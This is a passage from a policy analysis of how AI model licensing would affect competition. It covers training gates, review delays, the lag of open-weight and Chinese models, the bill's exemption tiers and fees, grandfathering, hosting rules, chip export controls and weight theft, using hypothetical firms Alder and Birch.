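A training gate could reduce the technical lead itself if followers are exempt. If a three-month wait before each run stretches Alder's cycle from six months to nine, as in the earlier example, Alder makes only eight months' worth of its normal progress in a year. An exempt Birch makes twelve months' worth and closes Alder's six-month lead in 18 months. If Birch has to wait as well, both companies slow down by a third and the capability gap stays the same, but Birch needs nine months instead of six to reach Alder's current level.

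### How far behind the followers are

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can all afford to comply, so fixed costs would hardly affect competition among them. Differences in review time would matter much more. If Alder were one month ahead of an equally rich rival but Alder's review took two months longer, the rival would release first. An administration that disliked Alder could cause such a delay without refusing it a license.

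The followers most likely to escape a license are Chinese companies and others that publish their models' weights. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that American companies have developed every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Open-weight models from any country have been closer, trailing the best closed models by four months on Epoch AI's overall capability index between January and May 2026. That gap is about as large as the one Epoch AI measured between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

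Estimates of how far open-weight models lag vary with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best one, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind in hacking ability in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide to performance on unfamiliar work, because developers can more easily train for a test they have seen. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, the gap has held steady at about six months, even though people say it is closing each time a strong open model comes out.

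Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived that talk in July 2026. The company claimed that K3 performed about as well as the best American models. But *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2% in a hacking assessment by the American and British governments, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Chris McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) still called K3 probably the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight one.

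If the best licensed models are four months ahead of open-weight models overall, a three-month American review that did not cover open-weight models would cut that lead to only one month on the market. In hacking, the lead would be three or four months after such a review. A 30-day review would have a much smaller effect, while a year-long review like the FDA's would put open-weight models about eight months ahead overall.

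A short lead also limits how much licensing can improve safety. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a downloadable Chinese model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Refusing a license to an American developer would not have kept this ability from anyone who downloaded GLM-5.3. Refusal might have given software companies more time to prepare, provided they could use the unreleased American model to find their own weaknesses first.

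### Exemptions and fees

Several recent bills put their heaviest duties on the largest companies. The most detailed is the July version of the FRONTIER Act. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, register and pay for a yearly audit. The bill licenses auditors rather than developers, but a law that licensed developers could use the same tiers.

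According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the top tier covers roughly five companies, which must also retain a licensed auditor. Tiers like these would reduce the barrier that Thomas found in the drug industry. But if only the top tier needed a license, the companies just below it would gain three months on those five with each release.

A rich company with no product would gain the most from revenue thresholds. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the discussion draft of June 2026 used one even to define a frontier developer. A laboratory funded only by investors could therefore have trained frontier models with no duties under the draft. The July bill closed part of this gap by applying its basic duties to everyone above the compute threshold, but its higher tiers cover only developers that exceed both a revenue and a spending threshold. A laboratory could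 spend $10 billion on AI and still avoid the yearly audit until its revenue passed $50 million.

The bill has no such exemption for emergency orders, which the commerce secretary could use against any frontier developer. A licensing law could similarly require every model with a given dangerous ability to pass the same safety tests, and exempt small companies only from the paperwork.

Exempting smaller companies also discourages them from growing past the threshold. In France, where many labor rules begin at 50 employees, companies just below that size are noticeably less likely to innovate. A startup just below an AI threshold might put off a larger training run for the same reason. Adding duties gradually as companies grow would weaken this effect but complicate the law.

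Congress could also scale fees to a company's size. A fee of 0.1% of revenue would cost Alder $4 million and the startup with $100 million in revenue $100,000. The FDA already waives its application fee for some small companies' first drug. But the fee is a small part of the cost of approval, and a discount would not pay for testing or shorten the wait. Small applicants would benefit more if the government ran the tests, as the SAFE AI Act draft proposes, or reviewed their models ahead of larger companies' models.

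### Older models, imports and hosting

A new licensing law would have to deal with models already on the market. Congress faced this problem in 1976, when it put medical devices under FDA review. It generally let existing devices stay on sale, and companies could sell similar new ones after a lighter review. Treating AI models this way, which is called grandfathering, would favor the developer that released first. In the example, Alder's lead over Birch grows from six months to nine.

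The advantage would not last long, because customers replace AI models much faster than medical devices. If SAFE's rules exempted existing models, its 18-month delay would create a bigger problem by giving every developer a reason to rush out what it could before the deadline. Congress could avoid this by giving existing models a temporary license and requiring a full review within, say, six months.

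Foreign models are harder to cover. A company that sells access to Americans over the internet has customers and payments that the government can reach, so it could face the same license as Alder. A company that only publishes weights may have neither. Congress could instead allow American cloud companies to host only licensed models. Earlier bills have proposed regulating companies that supply computing power. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, the 2024 bill from Mitt Romney's group of senators, covered cloud computing and advanced chips as well as models. California's vetoed SB 1047 would also have placed duties on computing providers, as CSIS points out.

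If Birch were a Chinese company that published its weights, a hosting rule would delay its model until month 9 for Americans who rent computing power, restoring Alder's six-month lead among those customers. Anyone with enough hardware could still download and run the model at month 6. If Birch refused to apply for the license, a cloud company would have to apply instead and vouch for a model it had not trained, probably with little information about the training data.

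A hosting rule would protect Alder's sales much better than it protected the public from misuse, because banks and hospitals would mostly obey it and criminals would not. It would also take cheap models away from American startups that build on them. A Mozilla report described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* found Chinese open-weight models drastically cheaper to use than American ones.

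### Would licensing hand the lead to China?

Opponents of licensing argue that it would delay American companies while Chinese ones carried on, and that the American lead of a few months is too short to allow any delay. President Trump gave a similar reason for canceling the signing of the AI executive order in May 2026. The worry grew over the summer. Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that China's advances had left American AI policy at a crossroads, and ABC News described China as closing the gap in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

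This is a strong argument against a year-long review or a training gate that applied only to American companies. Chinese models trail American ones by an average of seven months, so a year-long review would put comparable Chinese models on the market five months before American ones. A training gate would slow American research itself.

The argument is much weaker against a short review at release. A three-month review would cut a seven-month lead in released models to four months, but the lead inside the laboratories would remain seven months. The American government could still use an unreleased model for defense if its developer agreed. The main danger would be that customers switch to Chinese models, leaving American developers with less money for training.

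Supporters of licensing can also reply that the United States can slow its followers. Advanced AI needs advanced chips, and American export controls limit how many of these chips Chinese companies can buy. If the controls made Chinese developers progress 20% more slowly than American ones, the American lead would grow by 2.4 months a year, enough to make up a one-time delay of three months in 15 months. The 20% is illustrative, and nobody knows the true figure.

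Some chips also get past chip controls. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about chips that had allegedly reached China through the company Megaspeed. Huang claimed he knew of no diversion, according to Hashim and colleagues. If smuggling on that scale is common, the government cannot count on chip controls to make up for the delay caused by a long review.

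The larger the American lead over China, the longer licensing reviews can take without erasing it. Epoch AI has measured gaps ranging from four to 14 months. If American companies had to wait six months for approval, they would still be eight months ahead on the market at the largest gap, but two months behind at the smallest. People who want strict licensing therefore have a good reason to support tighter chip controls, even if they care little about competition with China.

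Theft could end the lead much faster than a review would. If a Chinese company obtained Alder's weights on the day Alder finished training, it would immediately have an equally good model, while Alder would still be waiting for its license. A security condition that prevented one such theft could preserve more of the lead than a three-month review would take away.
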